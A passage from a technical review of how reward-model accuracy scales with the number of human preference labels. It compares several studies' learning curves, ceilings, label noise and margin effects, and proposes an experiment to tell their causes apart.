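The earlier results of Kaufmann and colleagues on MultiPref imply one segment of a learning curve. When they ranked pairs by annotator agreement, the RewardBench 2 score rose by about 3 points over the last 30% of the training data. If the gap between the score and its limit shrinks as a power law, the remaining gap would be 15 points at the slow rate of n^(−1/2), 11 points at n^(−2/3) and 7 points at 1/n. Determining which rate applies requires an independent estimate of the limit.

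In their Best-of-N experiments on real text, Pukdee and colleagues used noiseless labels from a reward model, so the highest possible accuracy is 100%. Every label margin is then 1/2, so the excess pairwise error and the misordering rate are equal, and the curve cannot show how near ties affect them differently. They also trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 4,096 features. The two sizes they compare directly, 2,048 and 8,192 pairs, give 0.5 and 2 labels per weight, too few for the asymptotic rates to apply.

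Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 pairs, labeled by simulated Bradley–Terry annotators whose preferences came from an existing reward model. They let each trained model pick the best of 500 responses and measured how much the true reward improved over the base language model. This improvement depends on how well the model orders the best candidates, so it is a poor measure of accuracy on ordinary pairs. In a separate comparison with 40,000 pairs, they varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%, which corresponds to accuracy ceilings from 95% down to 62%. The simulation determines η for every pair, so the same setup could provide an exact curve of excess pairwise error.

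An older study fitted a formula to human labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives, for a model with P parameters trained on D pairs about helpfulness,

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·log(P/10^11) + 0.015·log(D/80,000).

If the logarithms are natural, the formula gives a model with 100 billion parameters an accuracy of 69.9% with 20,000 pairs and 72.0% with 80,000. These figures imply an exponent of 0.81 if the ceiling is 73%, 0.51 if it is 74% and 0.17 if it is 80%. The formula did not fit a dataset of summaries, where the curves changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion.

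| Source | Training pairs | Labels | Outcome | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 15 million | Forum vote totals | Accuracy on forum pairs, log loss elsewhere | None given |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Subsets of MultiPref | Human, ties removed | Accuracy and RewardBench 2 score | None given |
| Pukdee and colleagues | Including 2,048 and 8,192 | Reward model, no noise | Accuracy | 100% by construction |
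| Sun and colleagues | 5,000 to 40,000 | Simulated Bradley–Terry noise | Gain in true reward | Does not apply to this outcome |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Fit centred on 80,000 | Human | Accuracy | None in the formula |

### Other reasons a curve flattens

A reward model's accuracy levels off below the ceiling if the model cannot represent the true preferences. Suppose the ceiling is 75%, 2 points of error are permanent, and another 8 points at 10,000 pairs shrink as 1/n. Accuracy is then 65% with 10,000 pairs, 71% with 40,000 and 72.5% with 160,000. Someone who knew the ceiling but not the permanent error would fit an exponent of 0.66 to the first two accuracies, close to the rate for α = 1, and 0.34 to the last two. The ratio of gains still gives the correct exponent of 1, because the permanent error, like the ceiling,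 cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from another.

In the forum experiments, results depended heavily on model size, even though all three models were trained on the same labels, with the same noise. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any test with objectively correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two of them and got worse on harder ones, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.

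Pretraining also changes the slope of the learning curve, because a model that starts with useful features has less to learn from new labels. Starting from the forum-trained 72-billion-parameter model rather than the original raised accuracy on the Chatbot Arena votes from 62.2% to 65.5% after fine-tuning on 7,000 pairs, but only from 67.6% to 68.3% after 800,000. The two fine-tuning datasets differ in more than size, but the pattern is consistent with the model having already learned from forum data part of what it would learn from the larger dataset.

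Even noise-free labels can produce a slow learning curve. In one of their simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues generated labels that always favoured the better item, so the Massart condition held with h = 1/2 and the highest achievable accuracy was 100%. Over 100 runs, ordinary Bradley–Terry training averaged 70.8% accuracy with 25 pairs and 74.2% with 35. Between these sizes, error fell with an exponent of about 0.37, below the slow rate's 1/2. The items had 20 attributes and the network had 64 hidden units, so these samples were too small to show the eventual rate.

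Log-loss curves can also make a fast rate look slow, because uncertain labels keep the loss above zero even for a perfect model. If annotators split 75/25 on every pair, the minimum is 0.562. Suppose the loss above that minimum falls from 0.060 to 0.015 when the data quadruple, which is a 1/n rate. The total loss falls only from 0.622 to 0.577, and a power law fitted to the total would have an exponent of 0.05 rather than 1.

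The point at which improvement stops can also depend on the benchmark. When Wang and colleagues used their largest model to pick the best of 256 responses, its results on Alpaca Eval peaked after 0.6 million training pairs, while its results on Arena Hard kept improving until 10 million. Noise in the training labels cannot explain this difference, because both results came from the same training run. They point out that the judge's instructions call for concise answers on Arena Hard but not on Alpaca Eval.

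#### Tests without near ties

Removing near ties from a test set can make learning look much faster. Pukdee and colleagues filtered their tests on school math problems this way. Their reward model often preferred wrong answers, so they kept a pair only if the correct answer outscored the incorrect one by at least 2 reward units. If rewards are in Bradley–Terry units, a gap of 2 is a label margin of 0.38.

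The earlier linear model with 100 features shows the effect on a curve. Its reward gaps have a standard deviation of 1, and the table gives the share of pairs it misorders:

| Label margin | Share of test pairs | Misordered after 10,000 labels | Misordered after 40,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 16% | 33% | 21% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 16% | 9.6% | 0.7% |
| Above 0.1 | 69% | 0.3% | 0.0003% |
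| All pairs | 100% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Quadrupling the number of labels halves the misordering rate across all pairs but reduces it about a thousandfold on pairs with a margin above 0.1. For the same model and training data, the learning rate would therefore appear extremely fast on a test set limited to clear preferences and slower than n^(−1/2) on one limited to near ties.

### An experiment that could distinguish the causes

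A conclusive experiment would vary the number of human-labelled training pairs while keeping the model and test set fixed. The test pairs would be a random sample from the same source as the training pairs, with many independent votes on each. The experiment would measure both excess pairwise error and the misordering rate, separately for different label margins. None of the five papers above reports a curve that meets these conditions.

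The closest published result to a split by margin comes from the forum study, in which Wang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs whose vote totals differed by 1–2, 3–5, 6–10, or 11 or more. Accuracy on the Chatbot Arena votes was between 62.3% and 63.1% for every group. The group with the smallest differences did worst on RewardBench, at 79.9% against 84.2% to 85.5% for the others, but it did best on another benchmark, RM-Bench. This comparison divides the training pairs instead of the test pairs and uses only one training size, so it gives no rate for low-margin or high-margin pairs. A difference in vote totals is also not a label margin, since totals of 2 and 1 differ by as much as totals of 102 and 101.

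Splitting the remaining mistakes by margin would indicate their cause. If a linear model is correct, its mistakes become limited to pairs with smaller and smaller margins as the training data grows. If the model cannot represent people's preferences, or if the training pairs teach a different preference, some mistakes remain on pairs where most annotators agree, and both error measures level off above zero.

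Researchers should use separate votes to sort pairs by margin and to score the model. Otherwise, some near ties enter the clear group because their votes were lopsided by chance, and those same votes are then used to score the model.

Separate votes also help to estimate the ceiling. Averaging the larger vote share over all pairs overestimates it, because chance makes even exact ties look uneven. Using half the votes to choose a winner and the other half to score that choice underestimates it on average, because the first half sometimes picks the wrong response. With 100 votes per pair and normally distributed reward gaps with a standard deviation of 1, the two estimates would be about 0.4 points above and 0.8 points below the true ceiling. With 25 votes, they would be roughly 1.6 points above and 3 points below, which is enough to change the inferred rate.

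A test set of 2,000 pairs with 100 votes each would need 200,000 judgments, in addition to the training labels. The training sets could be nested random samples of 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 pairs, with several runs at each size. Researchers would also have to set the rule for when to stop training in advance, since the stopping point can change the result. Kaufmann and colleagues found that reward models trained on MultiPref with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss were most accurate on held-out pairs after two passes through the data, but scored better on RewardBench 2 after three.
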